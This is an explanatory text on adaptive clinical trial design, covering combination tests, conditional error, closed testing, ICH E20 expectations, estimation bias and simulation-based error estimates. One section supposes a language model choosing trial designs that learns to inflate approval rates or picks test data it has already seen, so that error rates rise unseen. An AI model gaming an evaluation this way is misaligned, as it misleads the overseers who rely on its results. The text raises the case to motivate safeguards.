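However the first stage turned out, a small second-stage p-value must be no more likely than its size implies. Recruiting new patients and using a valid test normally satisfies this condition. But investigators see more than a p-value at the interim analysis, such as side effects and early symptoms, so to be safe, the condition should hold given everything they know when they design the second stage. *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials* (Magirr, Jaki and colleagues, 2016) states the condition in this stronger form.

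As in the table, A(p₁) is the largest second-stage p-value that counts as success after a first-stage p-value of p₁. Suppose the treatment does not work, and the first stage of an inverse normal design gave a p-value of 0.10. The trial needs a second-stage p-value of 0.068 or less, and by the condition, the probability of getting one is at most 6.8%. This is true whether the investigators recruit 50 more patients or 5,000, and whatever their reasons. The same argument applies to every first-stage result, so the overall chance of a false positive is at most the average of A(p₁). The investigators chose the formula to make this average 2.5%.

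The proof doesn't use the rule for choosing the second stage, so the statistician needs to know only which second stage the investigators chose, not what they would have chosen with other data. They could use judgment, a secret algorithm or a coin toss, and they don't have to be able to explain or repeat the decision. A bad choice can waste money or reduce power, but it can't raise the error above 2.5%.

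The investigators must fix the hypothesis, the first-stage test, and the combination formula and its weights before the trial. They must settle the second-stage design and test before they see that stage's data. Between the stages they may change a great deal, including the test statistic. In a survival trial, for example, the best way to weight early and late deaths depends on when the treatment starts to help. *Adaptive Weight Selection for Time‐To‐Event Data Under Non‐Proportional Hazards* describes a design that chooses this weighting during the trial. ICH recommends methods with this kind of flexibility, but it still wants investigators to describe the rule they expect to follow.

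### Changes that nobody planned

A trial that began with an ordinary design has no combination formula. Müller and Schäfer (2004), in *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time*, showed how to redesign such a trial partway through. The statistician first calculates the conditional error, which is the probability, given the data so far, that the original test would reject the null hypothesis if it were true. The investigators may then replace the rest of the trial with any design whose type I error is no higher than the conditional error. The original test's conditional error averages 2.5% over all possible interim data, so the redesigned trial also has a type I error of at most 2.5%.

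Suppose investigators planned to recruit 200 patients and test once at the end, but look at the data after 100 patients and find a Z of 1.28. To reach 1.96 overall, the second half alone would need a Z of at least 1.49, which has a probability of 6.8% under the null hypothesis. They may now use 6.8% as the alpha for a new trial in new patients, and could, for instance, recruit 300 people and divide the 6.8% among three looks. The figure matches the 0.068 in the table because the original test gave its two halves equal weight, as the inverse normal method did in that example. Müller and Schäfer's method also allows investigators to change the spending function, the test statistic or the outcome measure, or to look at the data without using up any alpha.

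This avoids the problem with unplanned changes, provided that the original plan specified the exact rule for rejecting the null hypothesis. If that rule was vague, the statistician can't calculate the conditional error.

Investigators can repeat the step at each later change, with the latest conditional error as the new limit. *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* repeats it for every patient in a trial where an algorithm keeps adjusting the probability of assigning each treatment. Brannath and Fischer show that such sequences of conditional errors are mathematically equivalent to a common form of anytime-valid inference. Researchers using adaptive designs try to use the full 2.5% error allowance, which helps power, while those using anytime-valid methods care more about being able to continue a study past its planned end.

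### Choosing among treatments or groups of patients

Selecting a treatment at the interim analysis creates a further problem, because the one that looks best may be ahead only by chance. Closed testing deals with this. Suppose a trial compares doses A and B with a placebo. The null hypotheses are that A does not work, that B does not work, and, jointly, that neither works. The investigators may claim that A works only if they reject both A's own hypothesis and the joint one, each at the 2.5% level.

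If neither dose works, any false claim requires wrongly rejecting the joint hypothesis, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If only A doesn't work, a false claim requires wrongly rejecting A's own hypothesis, which also happens at most 2.5% of the time. The familywise error rate is therefore at most 2.5% whichever doses work.

To allow for selection, the investigators use a combination test for each hypothesis. Suppose the first-stage p-values are 0.04 for A and 0.20 for B. A Bonferroni correction for two doses gives a p-value of 0.08 for the joint hypothesis that neither dose works. The investigators drop B, and A's second-stage p-value is 0.03. They can use this value for the joint hypothesis too, because if neither dose works, then A does not work. With equal weights, the combined p-values are 0.005 for A's own hypothesis and 0.010 for the joint one, so they can claim that A works.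 If A had caused unexpected side effects, they could have continued with B instead under the same error limit.

*Adaptive enrichment trials* explains that the method works the same way for a subgroup and the full population. If the investigators restrict the second stage to the subgroup, that stage will include more subgroup patients than it otherwise would. The standardized difference for these patients still has the same distribution under the null hypothesis, so the condition on the second-stage p-value holds. The selection can also use a different outcome from the final test. *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection* covers trials that choose a treatment based on an early sign of benefit and then test the outcome that matters.

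Closed testing requires a test for every possible combination of candidates, so two doses need three tests, but ten need 1,023 unless the statistician uses a shortcut. Some investigators prefer a cruder method. Graf and colleagues describe a trial of indacaterol, a drug for chronic lung disease, that began with four doses and kept two after 14 days of treatment. The investigators pooled the data from both stages and applied a Bonferroni correction, which they acknowledged was somewhat conservative but simple. This analysis was valid because they had fixed the sample sizes in advance.

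### What the flexibility costs

Critics mostly accept that combination tests control type I error, but they object to the tests' efficiency and the way they weigh evidence. In 2003, Anastasios Tsiatis and Cyrus Mehta proved that for any adaptive design of this kind, there is a group sequential design that tends to reject the null hypothesis sooner when the treatment works and to give up sooner when it does not. The proof assumes that the adaptive rule is known in advance and that the group sequential design can look at the data at every sample size the adaptive trial might have reached. Defenders reply that a real trial can examine its data only a few times, and that no group sequential plan can respond to something its planners did not foresee. Still, the proof gives investigators a good reason not to use a combination test if early stopping is the only change they want.

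Carl-Fredrik Burman and Christian Sonesson objected in 2006 that the tests can give patients unequal weight. Suppose investigators plan two stages of 100 patients and then enlarge the second to 400. The two stages still get equal weight, so each second-stage patient counts half as much as a first-stage patient. Shrinking the second stage makes each of its patients count more, which can produce absurd results. Suppose the first 100 patients give a Z of 0.9, and the investigators cut the second stage to four patients, who happen to give a Z of 2.0. Those four count as half the evidence, so the combined Z is 2.05 and the trial succeeds. An ordinary analysis of the same 104 patients gives a Z of only 1.27. The error rate is still at most 2.5%, but few doctors would accept that weighting.

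Investigators can prevent this by setting a minimum size for the second stage, or by also requiring the ordinary test to succeed, which cannot add false positives. Another option is to give up the freedom to choose the second-stage size midway. Bowden and Mander (2014), in *A review and re-interpretation of a group-sequential approach*, recommend a design that fixes the formula for that size in advance and counts every patient equally.

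One example is a proposed knee arthritis trial whose funder was unwilling to commit to 129 patients per arm. The trial would begin with 50 per arm, stop if the result was very poor or very good, and otherwise use a formula to decide how many more to recruit, up to 90 per arm. The threshold for the final test would be 1.94. At the effect the researchers hoped for, this plan had about 69% power, compared with 80% for the fixed trial, but it needed fewer patients on average. The error guarantee holds only if the investigators follow the formula. The test can therefore weight all patients equally when the rule for changing the sample size is known and binding, but it needs weights fixed in advance when the rule is unknown.

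A third dispute concerns "promising zone" designs, which enlarge a trial only when the interim result is encouraging but not decisive. In *Adaptive increase in sample size when interim results are promising* (2011), Mehta and Pocock argue that the real benefit is financial, because a sponsor can start small and commit more money only after seeing promising results. Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull replied in *Adaptive sample size modification in clinical trials* (2015). According to the summary in *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* (2018), their analysis found that fixed and group sequential designs could match the power of a promising zone design with fewer patients on average.

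*Promising zone adaptive designs in phase iii trials*, from the consulting firm Berry Consultants, gives an example with 300 planned patients. The promising zone rule raised the average sample size to about 342 and added four or five percentage points of power, almost exactly the gain from a fixed trial of 342 patients. More than half of the trials that entered the zone would have succeeded with the original 300.

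Jennison and Turnbull also offered a better rule. They choose the total sample size n that maximizes

conditional power − γ × (n − n_min),

where n_min is the smallest size allowed and γ is the amount of power that would justify one more patient. They calculate conditional power for an effect size fixed in advance, not for the unreliable interim estimate. For a given power at that effect size, the rule gives the smallest average trial.

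Jin, Wu and Deng (2025), in *Optimal and Efficient Sample Size Re-estimation*, point out that a constant γ can recommend many extra patients even when the interim evidence is weak. They increase the penalty for each added patient when the data look like what a useless treatment would produce. With suitable settings, their rule keeps the same power and average size when the treatment works, and uses fewer patients when it doesn't. The critics are right that the original promising zone saves no patients on average, but a sponsor who can't fund the larger trial at the start may still reasonably choose it. None of these rules affects the false positive rate when the final decision is based on a combination test.

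### Letting a learned model choose the design

The proof doesn't depend on how investigators choose the second stage, so an AI model could choose it for them. Suppose a company has three candidate updates to its chest X-ray program. In the first stage, it compares each candidate with the current version on 2,000 patients. A language model then reads all the results, including the doctors' comments, and decides which candidate to continue with, how many more patients to include and whether to restrict the claim to adults. The company records the decision, collects X-rays from new patients and applies the combination formula with closed testing. If it listed every candidate and patient group beforehand, its chance of approving an update that satisfies the null hypothesis is at most 2.5%, even if nobody understands why the model made its choices.

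This protection matters more for a learned model than for a committee. If a company rewards the model for every approved update and uses an ordinary pooled test, the model could learn something close to Proschan and Hunsberger's worst-case rule without anyone intending it to. No such rule exists for a combination test, so the model can raise the approval rate only by choosing designs that are better at detecting real improvements.

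Hiding from the model which version produced each result would be a weaker safeguard than a combination test, which remains valid even if the model knows every label from the first stage. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr (2015) showed in *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* that reassessing the sample size can inflate the type I error rate of an ordinary test even when investigators do not know who received which treatment. This can happen when the treatment affects a second outcome, such as a side effect, that is correlated with the main one, because the second outcome gives clues about who is in which group. A language model could probably find many such clues in the doctors' comments.

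The argument also holds outside medicine, and *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) already applies the inverse normal method to experiments in economics. But a software developer may want to retrain the program on the first-stage data and test the retrained version in the second stage. As in the blood pressure study, the combined test would then show only that at least one of the two versions was better, so the retrained version needs its own test. If the old version had a p-value of 0.001 and the retrained one had 0.40, the combined p-value would again be about 0.009, although there is almost no evidence for the version the company plans to release.

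The combination test also controls error only in the decision, not in the estimates. If the model continues with the candidate that did best in the first stage, averaging that candidate's results over both stages will tend to exaggerate how good it is.

### When the model has already seen the second-stage data

The condition on the second-stage p-value is easier to violate in AI testing than in a clinical trial. A trial recruits its second-stage patients after the interim analysis, whereas an AI developer often takes test cases from an archive. Suppose the X-ray company has archives from 20 hospitals, the language model must choose one for the second stage, and the update is no better than the current version at any hospital. If the model has never seen the archives, the condition still holds whichever one it chooses, because the p-value at each hospital falls below u with probability at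 most u.

Now suppose the archives were in the model's training data, or the model can open the files, and it picks the hospital where the update happens to look best. The second-stage p-value is then the smallest of 20. After a first-stage p-value of 0.10, the chance of a false positive is 1 − (1 − 0.068)²⁰, or about 76%, instead of 6.8%. Averaged over all first-stage results, the error rate rises from 2.5% to about 21%. With 1,000 possible test sets, that average would be about 67%. The formula and weights have not changed, and the company's records would look the same in both cases.

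The update may also have been trained on the second-stage X-rays and their diagnoses. It could then do very well on them without being any better for new patients. A second-stage p-value of 0.0001 would lead to approval after about 83% of possible first-stage results. Choosing the hospital at random would not fix this, because the update would have an unfair advantage at every hospital.

Clinical trials have a subtler version of the problem. In a cancer trial that measures survival, many first-stage patients are still alive at the interim analysis, but their doctors already know whose tumors have shrunk. If the investigators use this knowledge to design the second stage, and then count those patients' later deaths as second-stage data, they have already seen part of the evidence they are treating as new. According to Magirr and colleagues, this can severely inflate the type I error rate.

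One remedy is to keep all of a patient's data in the stage in which the patient joined, and to fix in advance how long to follow the first group. The final test then leaves out any deaths in the first group after that point. Magirr and colleagues calculated that if investigators included those deaths anyway, the error could reach about 7% when half of the first group's deaths came after the cutoff and the stages had roughly equal weight. In more extreme cases it could reach 15%. These are upper limits, because reaching them would require investigators to predict exactly when the results will look most favorable, which is unrealistic. Investigators who must use all the deaths can raise the final threshold to allow for this worst case.

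The X-ray company could follow the same rule. If the language model received a patient's X-ray in the first stage, the patient belongs to that stage even if the diagnosis arrives a month later, because the model may have predicted the diagnosis from the image. The same applies to a patient who returns for a second X-ray. The safest second stage consists of new patients who arrive after the company has frozen the update and recorded the language model's decision. The dates are then evidence that neither system had access to these patients' data beforehand, and they are easier to check than a claim about what was in a training set.

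## What regulators require before they accept an adaptive trial

Regulators do not accept an adaptive trial just because a spending function or a combination test holds its false positive rate at 2.5%. They also have to judge how much the treatment helps and whether it is safe, and they need reason to believe that nobody improperly influenced the trial after seeing interim results.

ICH sets out these expectations in E20, its draft guideline on adaptive designs, which mainly covers confirmatory trials, the late-stage studies meant to show that a treatment works. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025. The only guideline it finalized at its June 2026 assembly was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), and no final version of E20 seems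 to have appeared by early December 2026. Until one does, existing regional guidance remains valid. In the United States this includes the FDA's 2019 guidance on drugs and its *Adaptive Designs for Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2016). The device guidance is relevant to AI because the FDA regulates much diagnostic software, such as a program that reads X-rays, as a medical device.

None of these documents is a law. The FDA describes its guidance as recommendations and lets a sponsor use another approach if it satisfies the statutes. In the European Union, however, companies applying to sell a drug must take such guidelines into account, according to Bretz, Rantell and Koch in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*.

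ICH organizes the draft around five principles, which apply to Bayesian designs as well as frequentist ones:

- The trial fits into a development program that has already answered earlier questions, such as which doses are worth testing.
- The sponsor plans the adaptations before the trial starts, and keeps them few and simple.
- The design limits the chance of erroneous conclusions, including false negatives and wrong judgments about safety.
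- The trial gives a reliable estimate of how large the treatment's effect is.
- The people who run the trial, and those who take part in it, learn nothing along the way that could change their behavior.

ICH includes a principle about the development program that the FDA's 2019 list of principles lacks. ICH is concerned that a sponsor may use one elaborate trial to replace a series of simpler ones. Suppose a sponsor takes two doses into an adaptive trial without having compared a wider range. It may pick the better of the two and keep the trial's error at 2.5%, but both doses may still be too high. ICH therefore says that an adaptive design should generally not replace a proper dose-ranging trial. Separate trials also give the sponsor time to consider the results of one before designing the next.

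### What the sponsor must fix in advance

How closely investigators must follow their plan depends on the statistical test. If the sponsor chooses a test that allows flexibility, such as a combination test for changes to the sample size, the dose or the patient group, the division looks like this:

| Planned change | What the sponsor fixes before the trial | What may still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early for success | The thresholds, or the spending function that produces them | The exact dates of the looks, for reasons unrelated to the treatment effect |
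| Stopping for futility | The criteria, and whether they are binding | Whether to stop, if the criteria are nonbinding |
| Changing the sample size | The smallest and largest size, and the weights for combining stages | The size itself, within those limits |
| Choosing a dose | The candidate doses and the method of testing them | Which dose continues |
| Narrowing the patient group | The candidate groups and the method of testing them | Whether to narrow recruitment |

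ICH prefers tests that do not depend on the adaptation rule because a committee may need to respond to surprises. If two doses work about equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, a committee bound by an efficacy rule could continue with the more dangerous dose. ICH asks that the plan allow for departures from the rule and list the kinds of findings that might justify them. If the test does depend on the rule, ICH wants the protocol to explain how important it is to follow the rule.

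Even when the test doesn't depend on the rule, without one nobody can calculate the trial's power or average size, and the monitoring committee may discover only mid-trial that it disagrees with what the sponsor intended.

An exact rule can also show which information the investigators used. Sponsors often recalculate the sample size from pooled data, which combine all patients without separating them by treatment. In a trial of the drug eliprodil for severe head injury, investigators used pooled data to update their assumptions about how patients would recover, then raised the sample size from 400 to 450. If the people who make such a change have also seen how the treatment arms compare, a reviewer may suspect that the comparison influenced the new number. The FDA notes that an exact formula, fixed beforehand, reduces this concern. With such a formula, anyone can check whether the pooled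 data lead to 450.

E20 does not cover unplanned changes. Müller and Schäfer's conditional error method can control the error for some of them, but the FDA strongly discourages sponsors from making such changes before discussing them with the agency, unless waiting would endanger patients. For medical devices, the FDA accepts that a change made after the study begins can be scientifically valid if the people making it do not know the outcomes by treatment. Replacing the treatments' names with "A" and "B" does not meet this condition, because people can still see whether A is doing better than B.

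A sponsor that changes a trial because of information from outside it has to convince the regulator that this information was the real reason. The FDA considers this very hard if the sponsor has seen any comparison between the arms.

### Who may see the interim results

In most adaptive trials, someone has to compare the arms before the trial ends. Regulators want an independent data monitoring committee to do this, made up of outside experts with no role in running the trial and no conflict of interest. Many trials already have such a committee to protect patients, and in an adaptive trial it can also recommend the planned changes. ICH asks that at least one member be a statistician experienced in interim monitoring, and that a separate group of statisticians, preferably from outside the sponsoring company, prepare the reports for the committee.

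The monitoring committee sends the sponsor a recommendation, such as "continue with the lower dose", without the results behind it. If it recommends ending the trial, it may share enough data for the sponsor to decide whether to stop. For complicated designs, the FDA suggests a second committee could handle the adaptations so the monitoring committee can concentrate on safety. The two committees would then have to agree on what they may tell each other.

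Leaked interim results can damage a trial in ways that no statistical method can repair. If doctors hear halfway through that the benefit looks small, they may take an unreliable early figure as proof that the drug does not work, recruit fewer patients and make less effort to keep the ones they have. The patients who stay may then differ from those who leave, and nobody can tell afterwards what the result would have been without the leak. Even in an open-label trial, where patients and doctors know who is receiving which treatment, ICH strongly recommends that they not see the overall results for each arm while the trial is running.

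A decision can itself reveal the results. Suppose a sponsor plans to recalculate the sample size so that the trial would have 80% power if the true effect equaled the interim estimate. At a one-sided alpha of 2.5%, each arm then needs about

n = 15.7/d²

patients, where d is the difference between the arms divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The planners hoped for a d of 0.35, which requires 128 patients per arm. After the interim analysis the sponsor announces a new target of 250. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate that d was √(15.7/250), or 0.25, and conclude that the drug is doing worse than the sponsor had hoped.

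Sponsors can make this calculation harder. They can allow only a few sample sizes, so that each one corresponds to a wide range of interim effects. For example, if the trial could only stay at 128 or grow to 250, and it grew whenever d was between 0.15 and 0.30, announcing the increase would reveal only that d was in that range. Sponsors can also put the details of the rule in a confidential appendix that the trial staff cannot read, or tell hospitals only that recruitment has not reached its target, without giving a new total.

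Regulators cannot tell from the trial data alone whether interim results stayed confidential, so they ask for records. A sponsor that applies to sell a drug after an adaptive trial must submit the minutes of the committee's closed meetings, the interim results and an account of whether the committee followed the anticipated rules. ICH also asks whether the kind of patients enrolled or the speed of recruitment changed noticeably after the interim analysis, because such a change could mean that information had leaked.

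Few software companies separate these roles. The engineers who built an AI update may also run the comparison, read the dashboard and decide whether to extend the comparison. If they know that the update is behind, they may repair a fault in one arm or decide that some unfavorable data are invalid. Hiding the estimated effect from them between looks would solve only part of this problem, because they could still infer something about it from an order to collect twice as much data.

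### Exaggerated estimates of benefit

A trial can correctly show that a drug works and still overstate how well it works. Doctors and patients weigh the benefit against the side effects, so a regulator needs an accurate estimate of the benefit as well as evidence that the drug works.

Suppose a trial gives each of two doses to 100 patients, and a placebo to another 100. The true improvement rate is 50% on either dose and 40% on placebo, so each dose has a true benefit of 10 percentage points. The observed rates for the two doses will differ by chance. Each has a standard error of 5 points, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, and an average size of 7.1 × √(2/π), or 5.6 points. The larger of two numbers lies above their average by half the gap, so the dose that looks better will show an improvement rate of about 52.8% on average. Its benefit will therefore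 appear to be about 12.8 points on average, rather than 10.

The investigators then give this dose to another 100 patients and placebo to 100 more. The new patients' results were not used to choose the dose, so they don't exaggerate its effect. Pooling both stages cuts the average overstatement in half, to 1.4 points.

The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates. If a developer tests ten versions of an AI model on 100 separate cases each, and every version's true success rate is 50%, the best-scoring version will score nearly 58% on average.

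Using only the second-stage patients would remove the bias but discard half the data. In the two-dose example, the estimate of the chosen dose's improvement rate would typically be off by 5 points using the second stage alone and by 3.5 points using both stages. (These are root mean squared errors, which count both bias and random variation.) The pooled estimate is usually closer to the truth but tends to err in the drug's favor. When sponsors have to choose between the two estimates, ICH expects the main one to have little or no bias. For some designs, statisticians have developed adjusted estimates that reduce the bias while losing less precision, and regulators want sponsors to plan for them in advance. For designs without such a method, the FDA asks the sponsor to assess the extent of the bias and present the estimate with suitable cautions.

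Stopping early for success causes a similar exaggeration, because a trial stops when its results happen to look unusually good. Under the O'Brien-Fleming-type plan with one look halfway and a threshold of 2.96, if the drug works well enough to give the trial 90% power, the average Z at the halfway look is about 2.3. A trial can therefore stop early only if its observed effect is at least 2.96/2.3, or 1.29, times the true one. About a quarter of trials would stop early, and these would overstate the benefit by about 55% on average. Trials that continued to the end would understate it slightly. The average overstatement across all trials would be only about 7%, but a doctor reading about a trial that stopped early would see one of the exaggerated results.

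Results continue to arrive after a trial stops because data take time to collect and check. ICH wants the sponsor to report both the analysis that led to the decision and one that includes all the data. The second estimate will often be smaller for the reason just described. In the dose example, too, the apparent benefit would fall from 12.8 points among the first patients to 10 among the later ones without any change in the drug or the patients. A regulator who sees such a drop has to consider whether selection alone could explain it or whether the trial changed after the interim analysis.

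The bias extends to outcomes correlated with the main one. If a trial stops because patients are living longer, its estimates of how often they went to hospital will probably look too good as well. The FDA considers this less well known than the bias in the main result.

### What a shorter trial can miss

Stopping a trial early after an efficacy test succeeds leaves fewer patients in whom to find side effects. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial that gives the drug to 500 people has a 39% chance of including at least one case. If the trial stops halfway, with 250 people on the drug, the chance falls to 22%. A single case would prove little anyway, since it might have happened without the drug. Harms that take years to appear also won't show up in a trial that follows patients for a few months.

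For this reason the FDA and ICH may limit how early a sponsor can look for success, or rule out early stopping altogether. The limit often applies to preventive vaccines, which large numbers of healthy people receive. One trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq was designed to enroll up to 100,000 infants to assess the risk of intussusception, a dangerous blockage of the bowel, but it measured the vaccine's efficacy in only some of them. Regulators accept early stopping more readily when the main outcome is death or irreversible harm, because patients on the inferior treatment have more to lose from a delay.

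Early stopping is also less of a problem if the patients in the analysis have been followed long enough. The FDA describes a trial of an artificial neck disc with a planned size of 500 patients. The sponsor scheduled an interim analysis for when the 340th patient had completed two years of follow-up. The trial met its criterion for success, and the agency approved the disc on those data.

A developer testing an AI update can face the same conflict. A thousand conversations may be enough to show that users prefer the new version but far too few to find a dangerous answer that it gives once in 10,000.

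### Aducanumab

The trials of aducanumab, an antibody that removes deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, had problems with estimation, planning and interim decisions. Its developer, Biogen, ran two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in people with early Alzheimer's disease. Each enrolled more than 1,600 patients and compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 78 weeks.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials for futility, because neither looked likely to succeed in an interim analysis of data collected up to the previous December. When Biogen later analyzed all the data collected before the announcement, including what had arrived since December, EMERGE turned out to be positive. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo (two-sided p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined slightly more than those on placebo.

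The interim forecast had gone wrong partly because the statisticians calculated each trial's conditional power by assuming that later patients would show the effect seen in both trials combined. This was reasonable for two identical trials, but the results were diverging, and ENGAGE's poor data lowered the forecast for EMERGE. On its own data, EMERGE would not have met the futility criterion. ICH now asks sponsors to check beforehand whether their interim estimates can support reliable decisions. For aducanumab, that could have included asking how often the rule would stop a useful drug if the two trials disagreed.

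Stopping for futility doesn't create extra chances to declare success, so a regulator could not dismiss EMERGE merely because Biogen had stopped it. But Biogen ran two trials, and if a drug does nothing, the chance that at least one of two trials succeeds at a one-sided 2.5% is about 5%, while the chance that both succeed is about 0.06%. Combining the two trials' high-dose results with equal weights by the inverse normal method gives a Z of about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Biogen had not planned this analysis, so it isn't conclusive either, but it shows how much ENGAGE weakened the case for the drug.

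Biogen attributed the disagreement to a protocol change. Partway through the trials, it had raised the high dose for carriers of a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, and more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE had received the full dose for long enough. The explanation is plausible, but Biogen arrived at it after seeing the results. Stopping the trials early also removed the best way to check it, because many patients never completed the 78 weeks.

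Regulators reached different conclusions from the same data. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against treating EMERGE as the main evidence that aducanumab worked, and the agency's own statistical reviewer was also unconvinced. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021 under its accelerated procedure, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients, and required another trial to confirm the benefit. The European Medicines Agency's committee recommended refusing approval in December 2021. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would give up the drug.

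The regulators needed a reliable estimate from completed trials and a plan, made in advance, for what to conclude if the two trials disagreed, so a stricter alpha would not have resolved the dispute.

### Who has to justify the design

ICH wants a "clear and compelling justification" for any adaptive design. The sponsor must explain why the trial needs to adapt, and compare its power, expected sample size and other properties with those of alternatives, including a non-adaptive trial. The FDA took a milder position in 2019, calling such comparisons good practice and leaving the final choice of design to the sponsor.

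Drug companies and European industry groups objected to the new expectation in their comments on the draft. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that they praised the guideline overall but argued that sponsors seem to need more effort to justify an adaptive design than a non-adaptive one. ACRO, an association of companies that run trials for drug developers, welcomed the guideline. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 guideline*, ACRO describes the lack of an international guideline as a hurdle for innovative research and asks that the final version encourage innovation in trial design.

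ICH makes this extra demand because a confirmatory trial is supposed to test a settled question, and a sponsor who wants to change the trial while it is running may not have settled the question. Each adaptation also adds uncertainty about whether information leaked and whether results from before and after the change can be combined. ICH says that a carefully planned interim analysis for success or futility, with an independent committee and enough safety data, "may add minimal uncertainty", whereas a design that changes several features may add a great deal.

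For simple designs, the industry has a good case. A fixed-size trial also depends on a guess about the treatment's effect, and Pocock's survey found planners whose guesses were far too optimistic. Sponsors of fixed-size trials rarely have to explain why they plan no interim analysis, even if one could have spared some patients an inferior treatment. If ICH asked all sponsors for the same comparison, an adaptive design would often prove better.

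Regulators are stricter about complex designs because reviewers cannot detect every failure from the final data and may need months to study the plan. The FDA offers to formally assess a trial protocol within 45 days, but it advises sponsors not to request this for a complex adaptive design unless they have already discussed the trial with the agency at length. ICH expects still more justification when no formula gives the type I error and the sponsor must estimate it by simulation, because nobody can simulate every situation in which the null hypothesis is true.

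## Simulated operating characteristics: estimating error when no formula exists

Statisticians can calculate the thresholds of a group sequential trial and prove that a combination test limits its error, but many adaptive trials are too complicated for either approach. A trial might start with three treatments, drop two based on a model that pools results across arms, and then compare the remaining treatment with a control. To estimate its false positive rate, statisticians simulate the trial thousands of times with patients for whom the treatments have no effect, and count how often the results meet the trial's criterion for success. They use similar simulations to estimate the design's other operating characteristics (its properties over repeated use), such as its power, its average sample size and the bias of its estimates.

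### From code to an error rate

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial is simple enough to show each step. Half of the participants received the vaccine and half a placebo, and the companies planned to analyze the results after set numbers of people had fallen ill. The null hypothesis was that the vaccine's efficacy, the percentage by which it reduces the risk of illness, was 30% or less.

The analysis was Bayesian. Such an analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value was before the trial, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. According to Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020), the prior was centered on an efficacy of 30%. It carried about as much weight as 1.7 cases of illness, so the data soon outweighed it. The trial would succeed if the posterior probability that efficacy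 exceeded 30% was high enough. A statistician could simulate it as follows:

1. Write the design as code, including the prior, the planned looks and the rule for success.
2. Choose the scenarios. If efficacy is exactly 30%, the vaccine group has 70 cases for every 100 in the placebo group, so each case has a probability of 0.7/1.7, or 41%, of being in the vaccine group. An efficacy of 60% can serve as an alternative.
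3. Generate 164 cases at random with that probability. Pause after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases to apply the rule, and record whether the trial succeeds.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of successes at 30% efficacy estimates the type I error, and the share at 60% estimates the power.
5. If the error is too high, raise the required posterior probability and run everything again. A requirement of 97.5% at every look would give an error of about 6%.

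The companies required 99.5% at the interim looks and 98.6% at the end:

| Cases so far | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Chance of first succeeding here if efficacy is 30% | Chance if efficacy is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 0.6% | 15.0% |
| 62 | 15 | 0.3% | 16.0% |
| 92 | 25 | 0.2% | 17.5% |
| 120 | 35 | 0.2% | 16.0% |
| 164 | 53 | 0.7% | 22.0% |
| Whole trial | | 2.1% | 86.6% |

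Statisticians can also calculate these figures exactly, because each case is a random draw with a known probability, so a design like this is a good check on simulation code. ICH asks sponsors to simulate a well-understood benchmark like this alongside any complex design they propose. It also asks for a report, before the trial starts, that justifies the choice of scenarios on clinical grounds and describes a few individual simulated trials. If the sponsor used custom software, the report should include the code and the seed, the number that lets a reviewer reproduce the same random draws.

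The companies later dropped the look at 32 cases for what Pfizer called operational reasons, and left the other thresholds unchanged. This lowered the error rate slightly, because it removed one chance to declare success. The journalist Reynald Castaneda reported that 94 people had fallen ill by the first interim analysis in November 2020. The announced efficacy of more than 90% implied that at most eight of them had received the vaccine, well below the threshold of 25 set for 92 cases. *A look at Biontech/Pfizer's Bayesian analysis of their Covid-19 vaccine trial* (skranz, 2020) calculated from these numbers that the posterior probability of an efficacy below 30% was less than one in a trillion. No plausible change to the schedule or the prior would have altered the decision. The final analysis, with 170 cases, put the efficacy at 95% (CRSToday Europe, 2020).

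### How many runs are enough

A simulated error rate is an estimate, so it varies by chance. If the true rate is p and the computer simulates N trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and the estimate will fall within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time. For a true rate of 2.5%, two standard errors is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 trials, 0.3 points with 10,000 and 0.1 points with 100,000.

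If a design's true type I error rate is 2.7%, a simulation of 10,000 runs has about an 11% chance of estimating it at 2.5% or lower, and the design will appear to pass. With 100,000 runs, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. ICH suggests 100,000 or more runs for each scenario when estimating type I error, but accepts fewer for power, where being off by half a percentage point rarely matters.

Tuning a design by simulation makes its estimated error too low. If a statistician tries 20 versions of a design, each with a true error of 2.7%, and simulates each one 10,000 times, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 2.4% on average. The estimated benefit of the better of two doses is exaggerated for the same reason. The statistician can avoid this bias by simulating the chosen version again with new random numbers and reporting only those results.

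### Scenarios that nobody simulated

More runs reduce the random error within a scenario, but they provide no information about scenarios that the statistician left out. Even when a treatment is useless, scenarios can differ in how often patients recover without it and how many drop out. Statisticians call such quantities nuisance parameters because they affect the trial's results but are not what the trial is meant to measure.

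This problem barely affected the vaccine trial, because its test depended only on how the cases divided between two equal groups, not on how common COVID-19 was. If efficacy is below 30%, more of the cases fall in the vaccine group and success becomes less likely. The error is therefore highest at exactly 30%, so checking that one scenario was enough to cover the whole null hypothesis.

Few complex designs are so convenient. Since nobody can simulate every combination of nuisance parameters, ICH expects sponsors to simulate a grid of values, show that it spans everything clinically plausible, and explain why results between the grid points cannot differ in any important way. The grid grows quickly as parameters are added. Twenty values for each of four unknown response rates make 160,000 scenarios, and running each one 100,000 times means simulating 16 billion trials.

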